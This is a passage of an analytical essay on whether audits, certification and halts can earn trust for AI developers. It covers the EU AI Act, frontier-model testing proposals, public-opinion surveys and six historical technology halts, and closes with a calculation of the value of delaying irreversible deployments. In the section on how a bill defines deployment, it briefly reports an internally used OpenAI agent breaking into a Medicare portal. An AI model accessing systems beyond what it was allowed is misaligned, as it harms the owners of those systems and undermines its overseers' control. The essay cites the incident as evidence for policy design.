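The European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI and sets requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. Before selling a high-risk system, its maker must complete an assessment showing that it meets the requirements. The system then carries the CE mark, the same mark used on toys and kettles.

The European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, partly to give people the confidence to use AI. Laux and colleagues object that the proposal treated a system as trustworthy if experts judged its remaining risks "acceptable". A system can meet that standard without deserving trust. Suppose software wrongly accuses 1% of benefit claimants of fraud, and its developer considers that rate acceptable. A claimant who can't find out why the software picked her, or get anyone to reconsider, has little reason to trust the system or the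 office that uses it. In Laux and colleagues' view, trustworthiness requires continuing controls, communication and accountability, so a label given before the system goes on sale can't settle whether it is trustworthy.

They also object to who would do the judging. Developers would assess many high-risk systems themselves. When they did use an outside auditor, they would choose it and pay its fee, so a strict auditor might lose business to a lenient one. (A regulator could reduce this danger by assigning the auditors itself and paying them from a levy on the industry.)

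People may also find empty safeguards reassuring. In a Japanese experiment that Laux and colleagues review, more people trusted an AI-assisted care plan over an ordinary one if the researcher assured them that a human was still involved. A developer could exploit this by adding a human supervisor who hardly affects the result.

Their criticism concerns the 2021 draft and the use of AI in public services, and some of it applies less well to the final law. *Beyond Trustworthy AI* points out that the Act as passed sets no explicit goal for human trust, so it can hardly have failed to meet one. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* reads the Act more favourably, treating the CE mark as a "proxy" for trustworthiness, with regulators overseeing the process behind it. Knowles and Richards want signs of this kind, but the value of a sign depends on the check behind it, and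 the final Act still lets developers assess most stand-alone high-risk systems themselves.

The high-risk requirements do not yet apply. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that postponed them came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the requirements for stand-alone systems were due to start. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives these dates:

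| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans on particular uses |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules, and enforcement of the duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that generates non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material |
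| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, education and policing |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices |

The law firm CMS attributes the delay to late technical standards and guidance, and to member states being slow to set up the authorities. A developer that wants to earn trust by passing an official check may therefore find that the check isn't ready.

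### Proposals for the most capable models

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York already require developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) to publish a safety framework and an evaluation of each model's risks. Amodei had supported such laws because nobody yet knew what form the dangers would take. By June 2026 he thought disclosure was no longer enough, mainly because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had proved so good at hacking.

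He proposed that a qualified third party should test every frontier model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control over AI, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. Either a government agency or private evaluators under government inspection could run the tests. If a model failed, the government could block or reverse its release.

In its *Advanced AI Framework*, published with the essay, Anthropic (2026) also asked for continuing disclosure of test results, risks and incidents. Quartz (2026) reports that the rules would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations by developers that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. Fines would depend on a company's global revenue and rise with repeated violations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to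 block dangerous AI deployments*. Some outside evaluation already happens voluntarily. Anthropic says it gives a team from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, much the same access as Anthropic's own employees.

OpenAI had published its own plan eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) explains that under this plan, the outside evaluator could not block a release. Such an evaluator might embarrass a company into waiting, but the company would still make the final decision. The institute adds that most of what the plan needs, including qualified assessors, does not yet exist.

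The wording of a law also determines which systems get checked. A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, *The Frontier Act* (2026), defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification or copying, and sensibly excludes handing it to outside evaluators. But a company that uses a model only internally has not deployed it under this definition, so a check required only at deployment would have missed the OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare portal.

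Critics of such proposals worry that companies will shape the rules to suit themselves, for instance by choosing tests they already pass. Rozen (2026), in *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*, reported that Anthropic promised "substantial financial backing" for its proposal while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, found that the strictest state AI bills had failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. Legislators may have copied existing practice because they knew companies could comply with it, so the pattern does not prove that companies improperly influenced the laws.

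Some details of Anthropic's proposal work against the company's interests. The government could block Anthropic's models too, and the revenue and spending thresholds would exempt most of its smaller rivals. But a large rival that had done less testing would have more catching up to do. The proposal also lets the government block a release only over the four named dangers, which protects companies from politically motivated blocks but prevents the government from acting on other kinds of harm. Legislators could guard against self-serving rules by asking what each company's proposal would have done about that company's past failures.

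### Whether checks raise trust

The best-known survey on this question, by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, covers 47 countries. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports that 46% of people were willing to trust AI systems, 70% thought regulation necessary and 43% thought existing laws sufficient. The survey also asked about eight safeguards, and on average 83% of people said a given safeguard would make them more willing to trust an AI system (KPMG, *Trust, attitudes and use of AI*, 2025). The share ranged from 86% for a right to keep one's data out of the system to 74% for assurance by an independent third party.

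These answers are weak evidence that safeguards would raise trust in practice. Respondents could agree with every item without giving anything up, and KPMG sells assurance. Respondents may have wondered who the third party was and who paid it. In survey experiments, where researchers vary what people see, certification labels have increased trust in AI systems, and people have valued outside audits more than a company's own.

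KPMG's report also includes a statistical model of what predicts trust. The strongest predictor by far (coefficient 0.62) combined belief that current safeguards are adequate with confidence in the organisations that develop and use AI. Expected benefits came next at 0.23, then knowledge of AI at 0.11, while worry about risks had a slight negative effect of −0.08. This fits Knowles and Richards's theory. However, confidence that companies and governments will use AI in the public's interest is very close to trust, so the strongest predictor partly measures the thing it is meant to predict. People who like AI may also give favourable answers to every question.

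A check can't reassure people who have never heard of it. In the same survey, 83% of respondents knew of no law, regulation or government policy on AI in their country. In the Czech Republic only 5% knew of any, although the EU had already adopted the AI Act.

Openness about AI can even reduce trust, as Eyal warned candour might in medicine. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) found that people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less, whether disclosure was compulsory or voluntary. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, reports that the 13 experiments had more than 5,000 participants. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor used AI for grading, and clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20%. Softer wording, such as saying that a human had reviewed the AI's output, did not prevent the drop. In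 a later paper, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann trace the effect to a feeling that work done with AI is less normal, less committed and less authentic.

These experiments don't show that audits would lower trust in developers, because they concern people who use AI, not the companies that build it. A professor who admits to using AI may seem to be neglecting her job, but publishing an audit may make a developer seem to take its job seriously.

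Trust fell even further when someone else exposed the use of AI, and a similar effect could matter for developers. Suppose a company loses 16 points of trust if it admits a fault and 32 if an outsider exposes it. Hiding the fault then loses less trust on average if the chance of exposure is below 50%, so a company that cared only about its ratings would hide any fault that outsiders were unlikely to find. An independent evaluator with full access makes exposure more likely, which gives even that company a reason to be honest.

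### When a developer passes and people still distrust it

A check deserves trust if trustworthy developers pass it and untrustworthy ones fail, but people may trust a check whether or not it does this. In the earlier invented example, 30 of 100 developers were untrustworthy. Suppose there are two checks, one strict and one lax, and 95% of the trustworthy developers pass each. Only 20% of the untrustworthy developers pass the strict check, but 80% pass the lax one.

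| What is known about the developer | Chance that it is untrustworthy: strict check | Chance that it is untrustworthy: lax check |
|---|---|---|
| It passed | 8% | 27% |
| It passed, but a suspicious public distrusts it | 12% | 35% |
| It passed, but a discerning public distrusts it | 27% | 59% |

Passing the lax check proves almost nothing, since the chance was 30% to begin with. But if people can't tell the two checks apart, both will earn the same trust, and developers will prefer the lax one.

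The public's distrust can still be informative after a strict check. If a discerning public distrusts a developer that has passed one, the chance that it is untrustworthy is almost back to where it started. The auditors should then find out what people have noticed that they themselves missed. (The figures assume that the auditors and the public judge independently. If people distrust the developer only because of something the auditors have already investigated, their distrust adds nothing.)

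People may also distrust the checker, and many Americans would distrust a federal agency in that role. KPMG found that 78% of respondents in advanced economies had at least moderate confidence in universities and healthcare institutions to develop and use AI in the public's interest. University evaluators might therefore be more convincing, although KPMG did not ask who should carry out checks.

Other people may believe the results but worry about something else. In the same survey, 85% were concerned about cybersecurity, 83% about losing human contact and 80% about job losses. Of these, only cybersecurity is among the four dangers in Amodei's proposal. Someone who expects an AI system to take her job has no reason to be reassured by a test showing that it can't help build a biological weapon.

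A developer that has passed strict checks on the dangers people fear has a good answer to the charge that it is unsafe. Delaying a release until its poll ratings recover would then deprive users of the product without making anyone safer. If a regulator had promised to allow any system that passed, blocking a release because of a poll would be unfair to the developer. But the regulator could add a new test if the public raised a danger that the existing ones had missed.

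A developer that passes the checks may still lack public permission. For example, people living near a data centre could refuse permission even if an auditor found that the centre was quiet.

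## What happened when technologies were halted

Halting has drawbacks and doesn't always restore trust, even if it looks like the cautious choice for a distrusted developer. Governments, companies and universities have halted vaccines, crops, cars and experiments for reasons that often had little to do with distrust.

### Four kinds of halt

| Kind | Who usually acts | How it ends | What it is for |
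|---|---|---|---|
| Pause for investigation | A developer or a regulator | Investigators reach a finding, often within weeks | Learning whether a suspected danger is real |
| Conditional moratorium | Governments, or a whole industry | Someone meets the condition, such as passing a law | Putting missing rules in place before use spreads |
| Regulator's suspension | A regulator, against one developer | The developer satisfies the regulator or gives up | Protecting people while the developer corrects its conduct |
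| Permanent withdrawal | The developer | It has no planned end | Leaving an activity the developer no longer thinks right or worthwhile |

A halt can change from one kind to another. The halt to care.data, England's scheme for sharing medical records, began as a six-month pause and ended as a withdrawal. A halt can also succeed without raising trust. If investigators find a real danger during a pause, people may justifiably be more worried at the end than at the start.

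### The Johnson & Johnson vaccine

On 13 April 2021, two American health agencies recommended that doctors pause use of Johnson & Johnson's Covid-19 vaccine. Six people had developed a rare clot in the veins that drain the brain soon after being vaccinated, according to *Response of Unvaccinated US Adults to Official Information About the Pause*. By then, doctors had given nearly seven million doses, so the known rate was about one case per million doses. The agencies lifted the pause ten days later and added a warning about clots.

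Officials ordered this pause because of a specific medical question, not public distrust. They worried that the pause itself might damage trust and put people off vaccines.

*Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS)* used two large online surveys to study how the pause in Johnson & Johnson's Covid-19 vaccine affected people's willingness to be vaccinated. A third of respondents had not heard of the pause. Among unvaccinated people, the share who were hesitant rose before and during the pause, then levelled off. The researchers concluded that the pause was unlikely to be a major barrier to vaccination. The trend is hard to interpret, though, because willing people kept getting vaccinated and leaving the group, which would have pushed up the hesitant share of those who remained. Reactions also depended on how much people already trusted the health authorities.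 People put off by the pause were less inclined to have any Covid-19 vaccine, not just Johnson & Johnson's.

Europe allows a better comparison, because some countries paused the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine in mid-March 2021 over similar clots and others carried on. *Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy* found that hesitancy rose by four percentage points in the week after the suspension, but most of the effect soon faded. *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* found no significant difference in later vaccination rates between countries that paused and those that did not. AstraZeneca's vaccine lost ground to its competitors in both groups. News of the clots reached everyone, so it probably did more damage than the pauses.

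The American pause on Johnson & Johnson's one-dose vaccine did little harm because Pfizer and Moderna were already supplying most of the country's vaccine. The people most likely to lose out were those whom doctors could not easily reach for a second dose, such as homeless people. Confidence in vaccination generally held up better than demand for Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, which never recovered. American regulators restricted it in May 2022 because of the clots, and its authorisation ended in 2023.

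An AI developer could copy this kind of pause if it found a particular fault, such as a model that gives dangerous advice about drug doses. Investigators would have a question to answer, and the pause would end when they answered it. A developer that paused only because its poll ratings were low would have no such question to investigate and no clear point at which to end the pause.

### Europe's stop on new GM crops

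The European Union stopped approving genetically modified (GM) crops in October 1998 without passing a law to do so. It had approved nine varieties between 1994 and 1998, according to the Global Farmer Network, a farmers' group that favours the technology. Austria banned one of them in February 1997, and other countries followed with their own bans. In June 1999 several governments declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the supply chain. Approvals resumed in May 2004, once those rules were in force, starting with a sweetcorn made by Syngenta.

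Sources disagree about how much public distrust caused the stop. *WTO Ruling Against EU Unlikely to Increase GM Acceptance*, published by the anti-GM campaign group GMWatch, describes it as a response to intense public concern. The United States, Canada and Argentina, whose farmers export GM crops, thought it had more to do with protecting European business, according to Our World Is Not for Sale's *Biotech industry hails WTO ruling, greens annoyed*. Both explanations may be partly true, since a government that wants to keep out foreign grain can use its voters' fears to justify doing so.

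The three exporting countries complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), and a panel ruled in 2006 that the moratorium had been illegal. CORDIS's *WTO panel rules EU 'moratorium' on GMOs was illegal* dates the moratorium from June 1999 to August 2003, the month in which the exporters asked for a panel. The delay broke WTO rules, which require members to decide on applications without "undue delay". The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) counted more than 25 products awaiting a decision, some of them since 1998. The panel did not rule on whether GM crops were safe, and it left the new labelling rules alone, as the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament pointed out.

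American industry groups estimated that the halt had cost exporters about $300 million a year, according to CORDIS. These groups had a stake in the dispute, and their figure measures lost sales, not harm to Europeans, who had plenty of other food. Poorer countries may have lost more. An American official quoted by FoodIngredientsFirst complained of a "chilling effect" on the adoption of biotechnology, and the US government feared similar restrictions in Africa and China, according to the same article. Farmers in the Americas kept planting GM crops throughout, so the technology spread without Europe.

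EU officials had hoped that labelling and traceability would reduce consumers' mistrust, according to GMWatch. There is little sign that they did. After the ruling, Greenpeace predicted that American companies would not sell "a bushel more" of GM grain because of it. For the next two decades, the only GM crop that EU farmers grew on any scale was an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain. Europe imported a great deal of GM soya for animal feed. People accepted these imports, or did not notice them, without trusting the companies that developed the soya.

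Even so, the moratorium ended, because governments could meet its condition by writing labelling rules. They could not have made the public trust the seed companies. The labels also helped people who still distrusted the companies avoid the products.

The moratorium's weakness was that nobody had enacted it. Companies with pending applications had no decision to appeal and no official list of what they still had to prove. An AI regulator that delayed applications without announcing a halt would leave developers in the same position, and might lose in court even if its concerns were justified.

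### Cruise's driverless cars

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and dragged her 20 feet, according to Silicon Republic's *California suspends Cruise’s robotaxi permit over safety risks* (2023).

On 24 October the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits to carry passengers and to test driverless cars. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) cites legal grounds including that the cars were "not safe for the public's operation" and that the company had "misrepresented" safety information. KQED, a local broadcaster, reports that Cruise had failed to disclose full details of the collision. Cruise replied that it had shared its video promptly, but in November 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors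 that it had filed a false crash report that left out the dragging.

The regulator's distrust, which was based on evidence, was a reason for this halt. Many San Franciscans already disliked the cars and city officials had opposed Cruise's expansion, but state regulators approved it anyway in August 2023. A serious injury and an incomplete account of it later stopped the company within three weeks of the injury.

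The suspension was narrower than a ban. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver, and the DMV told the company what it had to do to reapply for its permits. Cruise never regained them. It took its driverless cars off the road across the United States, its chief executive resigned in November 2023, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion on it.

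Passengers lost much less than investors did, because Waymo, a competitor owned by Google's parent company, kept its permits. By spring 2025, Waymo was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week in several cities. If the DMV had suspended every driverless car, it would have punished Waymo for Cruise's report and given other companies less reason to be candid.

### Target Malaria in Burkina Faso

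Target Malaria, an international research group funded by the Gates Foundation, had worked with scientists in Burkina Faso since 2012. It hopes eventually to use gene drive, a technique that makes nearly all of an animal's offspring inherit a chosen gene, so the gene spreads through a wild population. On 11 August 2025 the team released male mosquitoes that were genetically modified but had no gene drive near a village in the west of the country. Target Malaria says it held permits from two national agencies and that local communities had agreed.

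A week later the authorities told the team to suspend its work, and four days after that, on 22 August, the research ministry announced that the project was over. APAnews reports that officials sealed the buildings where the mosquitoes were kept and planned to destroy the remaining samples.

Patinvoh's *Burkina* (2025) notes that the ministry did not say why it stopped the project. A coalition of local groups had criticised the release and welcomed the decision as a defence of the country's "scientific and health sovereignty", according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *Burkina Faso lauded for terminating ‘Target Malaria’ project*. The government may have shared the coalition's distrust of the science, and it may also have wanted to be rid of a foreign-funded organisation. EWN's *Burkina stops Gates Foundation's anti-malaria campaign* (2025) describes Target Malaria as the latest foreign-funded organisation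 to come under pressure from the country's military rulers. Without a stated reason, the researchers could not know what would change the government's mind.

Nobody in Burkina Faso lost protection that August, because the release was a small experiment. Malaria cases still fell by 32% between 2024 and 2025, to about 7.3 million, and deaths fell by 44%, to just under 2,000, according to allAfrica's *Burkina Faso Records Dramatic Drop in Malaria Burden* (2026). The country had also introduced a malaria vaccine, and Nabaloum (2026) describes its effects in *Two years after the introduction of the malaria vaccine*. But the halt may still do harm, since any benefit from gene drive would have come years later. If gene drive worked and would have prevented half of the remaining deaths, each year of delay would mean nearly a thousand more deaths.

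Research continues in other countries. Scientists in Tanzania are working on mosquitoes that cannot transmit malaria (allAfrica, *Tanzanian Researchers Adopt Gene Drive Technology As a Promising Tool Against Malaria*, 2026). LSHTM's *New study to evaluate genetically modified mosquitoes for malaria control in Djibouti* announces a trial in Djibouti. Burkina Faso has therefore given up its influence over how researchers develop the technology, although gene-drive mosquitoes released elsewhere could one day cross its borders.

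### Harvard's solar geoengineering experiment

Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for instance by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere. Harvard's Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) would have been the first outdoor experiment with such particles in the stratosphere, according to *Do small outdoor geoengineering experiments require governance?* (Jinnah, Talati and colleagues, 2024). The researchers planned to release about four and a half pounds of chalk dust or sulphates from a balloon and measure how the particles behaved. One researcher said that an average airliner emits more than that amount every minute, according to the environmental magazine Grist.

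Harvard researchers planned to release particles into the stratosphere to study solar geoengineering, but they never did. A flight planned for June 2021 over Kiruna, in northern Sweden, would only have tested the equipment. That February, the Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, joined Swedish environmental groups in demanding that Harvard cancel the project. The Swedish Space Corporation withdrew from the flight, and Harvard's independent advisory committee put it on hold until the researchers had consulted the Swedish public. In March 2024, Harvard announced that the lead scientist, Frank Keutsch, was "no longer pursuing the experiment".

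People involved give different reasons for the project's end. In Scientific American's *High-Profile Geoengineering Experiment Shuts Down*, Keutsch says it was "time to focus on other innovative research avenues". His former co-leader, David Keith, who had moved to the University of Chicago in 2023, says in *Controversial Harvard Geoengineering Project Abandoned After Advisory Committee Report* that critical news coverage and pressure from activists had made it harder to go ahead. The Indigenous Environmental Network (2024) credits "years of sustained resistance". Opposition clearly stopped the Swedish flight and probably helped to end the project, but a leader's departure and three years without a launch may also have contributed.

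Opponents rarely questioned the competence or honesty of Harvard's scientists. They thought the experiment would bring the world closer to a technology that nobody should use, and that might give governments an excuse to keep burning fossil fuels. Johanna Sandahl, head of the Swedish Society for Nature Conservation, told Grist that nobody could judge the test apart from the dangerous technology it would help develop. Better safety checks could not have answered her objection. Opponents also complained that nobody had consulted local people, which Harvard could have done before choosing the site.

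In their letter, the groups demanded "full, global consensus" before any such research, a condition as hard to meet as the consensus scientists had required for heritable genome editing. The committee had no clear alternative. One member, when asked whether the flight would need the support of some share of Swedes or of the whole world, said "we haven't crossed that bridge yet". Opinion surveys suggest that it matters whose support is sought, because people in China, India and the Philippines are more open to solar geoengineering than people in richer countries.

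In its final statement, the SCoPEx Advisory Committee (2024) recommended that Harvard set clear criteria for any future launch and consult people near the site. In April 2024, University of Washington researchers began spraying salt particles from a retired aircraft carrier in Alameda, California, to study how to brighten clouds. According to Poulin's *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer*, the city council did not know about the spraying until *The New York Times* reported it, and in May the council voted unanimously to stop the work.

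When SCoPEx was halted, the world lost only the data it would have collected, since the experiment would not have cooled anything. That loss matters most if a government one day considers geoengineering in an emergency and has to rely on computer models alone.

### Facial recognition and the police

Three large companies limited their sales of facial recognition in June 2020, within three weeks of the murder of George Floyd by a Minneapolis police officer. IBM said on 8 June that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition software, and condemned its use for mass surveillance and racial profiling. Two days later Amazon barred the police from using its software, Rekognition, for one year, hoping that Congress would pass a law. Microsoft said on 11 June that it did not sell facial recognition to American police departments and would not do so until a national law governed its use.

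IBM withdrew a product, Amazon announced a pause with an end date, and Microsoft set a condition. All three were responding partly to distrust of the police rather than of themselves. The protests were about the police, and people feared what officers would do with the software. There were also doubts about the products. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph, including IBM's and Microsoft's. None of the programs was wrong about more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but one was wrong about nearly 35% of darker-skinned women.

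Congress passed no such law, and the three limits developed differently:

- **IBM** won a contract worth about £55 million in 2023 to develop the British Home Office's biometrics system, which includes facial recognition. It said that this was consistent with its 2020 promise because the system was not for mass surveillance. Critics thought it broke the spirit of the promise.
- **Amazon** extended its ban in 2021 "until further notice". The ban covers matching faces in criminal investigations, with an exception for finding missing people, and Amazon still sells Rekognition to other customers. In early 2024 a Justice Department list of AI projects showed that the FBI was starting to use Rekognition to search images and video.
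- **Microsoft** went further in 2022 by retiring tools that claimed to read people's emotions and by requiring customers to apply for access to its facial recognition. In 2024 it also barred American police departments from using the OpenAI models it sells for facial recognition.

It is unclear whether these limits raised trust in the three companies. The police lost little, because they could buy the technology from specialists such as NEC and Idemia. They could also use Clearview AI, which built its database by copying billions of photographs from the web without asking the people in them. Its chief executive told the BBC in 2023 that American police had run almost a million searches on it. The limits therefore did little to protect people who feared police use of facial recognition, though the three companies could say that they no longer sold it to the police.

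### Whether a less careful rival makes withdrawal pointless

Companies that are under pressure to stop often say that someone worse would take their place. The argument runs:

1. A rival can deploy something similar.
2. The rival is less careful.
3. The rival gains from the withdrawal, meaning that it will deploy more, or sooner, than it otherwise would.
4. Withdrawing therefore makes nobody safer and may make people less safe.

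Supporters of SCoPEx made this argument about their own field. Gernot Wagner, who once ran Harvard's geoengineering programme, said that when responsible researchers hold back, it "gives ample room for irresponsible actors with all sorts of crazy ideas" (quoted in Temple, 2024, *Harvard has halted its long-planned atmospheric geoengineering experiment*). Holly Jean Buck, a social scientist at the University at Buffalo, warned in 2021 that private companies or the military might take over if opponents kept blocking open research.

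A rival did appear in 2022, when Make Sunsets, an American start-up, began launching balloons filled with sulphur dioxide in Mexico, which it funds by selling "cooling credits". The Mexican government responded by announcing a ban. Another rival, Stardust Solutions, founded in March 2023, has raised $75 million (Young, 2026, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*). It wants governments to pay it to spread reflective particles.

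Make Sunsets fits the description of a less careful rival, and most researchers in the field oppose what it does. The start-up told American regulators in 2025 that its balloons had released about a tenth of a ton of sulphur dioxide, more than 40 times the weight of the particles SCoPEx planned to release. That is still too little to affect the climate; the eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 put some 15 million tons into the stratosphere.

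Stardust is harder to judge. *Global cooling startup raises $60M to test sun-reflecting technology* (Hiar and Mathiesen, 2025) reports that the company planned to first test its particles inside an aircraft without releasing them. Critics objected to its secrecy, and Wagner said investors should not have given it the money. *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed* (Hiar, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Stardust disclosed that the particles were silica and described its technology in six papers.

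Harvard's withdrawal is hard to blame for either company, because both existed before Harvard cancelled the experiment in March 2024. Both started after the Swedish flight fell through in 2021, so the long delay might have encouraged them. But neither obviously needed Harvard to stop, since a university balloon carrying a few pounds of chalk would not have competed for Stardust's government contracts or Make Sunsets' customers. Wagner said that SCoPEx had "widened the operating space" for other researchers, and it may have done the same for start-ups by making the subject respectable. If so, going ahead with the experiment would have helped the two companies too.

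More careful groups also began working on cooling the climate. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency is spending £56.8 million on research into it. Symes's *Exploring Climate Cooling* (2026) says any new outdoor experiment must go through local consultation, a published environmental assessment and an independent committee. In October 2026, more than 250 people met in Reykjavik to discuss intervening in the climate, though they remain divided over money and governance, according to Heatmap News' *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026). The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a researcher's finding that rogue players are unlikely to seize control of the Earth's temperature.

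| Halt | Who could fill the gap | Were they less careful? | Did they gain from the halt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson & Johnson vaccine | Pfizer and Moderna | No | Perhaps slightly |
| GM crops in the EU | Growers and seed companies abroad | They had looser rules, but many were the same companies | No clear sign |
| Cruise | Waymo | No, it kept its permits | Yes |
| Target Malaria | Teams in Tanzania and Djibouti | No sign of it | No clear sign |
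| SCoPEx | Make Sunsets, Stardust and the British programme | Make Sunsets was; Stardust is disputed; the British programme is not | Possibly, from the delay after 2021 |
| Facial recognition | Clearview AI and specialist suppliers | Clearview was | Probably little, since they already served the police |

Someone could fill the gap in all six cases, but the three premises don't all clearly hold in any of them. Waymo gained the most and was the more careful company. Clearview was careless, but the companies that withdrew had sold little to the police, so they left Clearview few new customers.

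Some invented figures show how much depends on the third premise. Suppose a developer's product would have a million users and seriously harm one in 1,000 of them, or 1,000 people. A rival's version harms three in 1,000. If the developer withdraws and 20% of those users go to the rival, 600 people come to harm, so the withdrawal helps. If half of them go, 1,500 people do, and it makes things worse. The two choices are equally harmful when a third of the users switch. A developer that appeals to its rivals should therefore estimate how many users would switch, which it may be able to do by looking at what happened when its own service was down or unavailable in a country. (The sum leaves out the benefits lost by people who use neither product, and it is a poor guide where the harm could be a catastrophe.)

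Even if all three premises hold, they count only against one company withdrawing alone, not against a rule for every company. A regulator that can also stop the rival has no reason to accept the argument, though it may have no power over a rival abroad. A company's withdrawal can also help bring about such a rule. Amazon and Microsoft hoped theirs would, but Congress did not pass one.

The argument is also tempting to developers because any company can make it about any other. If two developers each believe the other is less careful, both will deploy, even though at least one of them is wrong.

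### How much the cases can prove

Six halts are too few to show how halts usually turn out, and they are not a fair sample because they are well known for the fights over them. A company that quietly delays a product for three months, fixes it and releases it gets no headlines, so successful halts are probably under-represented.

Only the vaccine studies measured confidence or uptake closely enough to detect a change, and pandemic vaccines are unusual because people badly wanted them and had alternatives. In the other cases, nobody knows what would have happened without the halt. Europeans might have disliked GM food even more if approvals had continued, or they might have got used to it.

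SCoPEx and Target Malaria were experiments, not finished products, so halting them meant losing knowledge rather than a service people already used. No developer or regulator in the six cases held back a product that had passed strict independent checks only because the public distrusted its maker. The European moratorium came closest, but governments there were also waiting for labelling rules that did not yet exist.

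## When the harm could be catastrophic or irreversible

After one of Cruise's taxis dragged a pedestrian, California suspended the company's permits, which prevented its driverless cars from hurting anyone else there. But some AI systems might cause harm that nobody could stop in time or repair afterwards. That possibility affects how valuable a delay is and how much anyone should rely on the public's opinion of a developer.

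### What the two words mean

A harm can be irreversible without being catastrophic, and vice versa. It is irreversible if nobody can restore the earlier state of affairs, and catastrophic if it is too large for a society to absorb.

| | Can be undone | Cannot be undone |
|---|---|---|
| Limited | A chatbot gives bad tax advice, and its maker corrects it and pays the fines | A company lets people download a model, then learns that it is good at writing scam emails |
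| Catastrophic | Hackers use a model to shut down a continent's banks for a month | Terrorists use a model to design a virus that kills a tenth of humanity |

This section calls a harm "irreversible" if a society cannot get back to where it was. A broader definition would cover every death, since death is irreversible for the person who dies.

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2006) proposes a separate rule for each kind of harm. He argues that regulators who face an irreversible harm of unknown size and likelihood should give something up now to keep the option of preventing it later. When the harm could be catastrophic, they should take special precautions against the worst case. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2018) also counts a loss as irreparable when remedies exist but aren't enough.

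A developer can't earn trust by trial and error if the first serious error is a catastrophe. Airlines earned trust over decades in which investigators studied crashes and manufacturers fixed the causes. A clean record also proves little when the feared event is rare. A developer whose releases each carry a 1% chance of catastrophe has about a 90% chance of completing ten releases safely. If people initially think a developer is equally likely to be this dangerous or perfectly safe, ten safe releases lower the chance that it is dangerous only from 50% to 47%.

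Compensation is also impossible. Hansson's rule lets a country build a data centre beside people who gain nothing from it, as long as the country compensates them for their losses. But nobody can compensate people who have died, and the losses of a ruined country would be more than any company could pay.

A catastrophe could also harm people everywhere, including those who have never used the system and whose governments had no part in approving it. Even a developer that is popular in its own country would not have permission from most of the people it put at risk.

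### What a delay is worth

Two papers explain why postponing an irreversible decision can be worthwhile. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) examined the development of natural areas, and Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974) considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests.

Clearing a forest is irreversible, but a planner who waits a year can still clear it then, and by that time biologists may have found out whether its plants contain anything valuable. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they aren't averse to risk. Economists call the benefit of waiting for information "quasi-option value", shortened here to "option value".

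The same reasoning applies to an AI system. Suppose deploying it yields 100 units of benefit if it is safe and loses 1,000 if it is unsafe, and there is an 8% chance that it is unsafe. A delay would reduce the benefit by 10 units.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 0.92 × 100 − 0.08 × 1,000 | 12 |
| Delay, learn the truth, and deploy only if the system is safe | 0.92 × 90 | 82.8 |
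| Delay, learn nothing, then deploy | 0.92 × 90 − 0.08 × 1,000 | 2.8 |
| Deploy now, if the developer could stop the loss at 50 | 0.92 × 100 − 0.08 × 50 | 88 |

The two delays last equally long and cost the same, but one is worth 80 more because the developer learns something from it. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) call this difference the option value. A delay from which the developer learns nothing is worse than deploying at once. If the developer can switch the system off before it does much damage, deploying now is better than even the delay that reveals the truth, so waiting makes sense mainly for harms that nobody could stop.

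Even a poor test justifies a short delay when the possible loss is this large. If the test passed every safe system but caught only one unsafe system in eight, the delay would be worth 12.8, still slightly more than deploying now.

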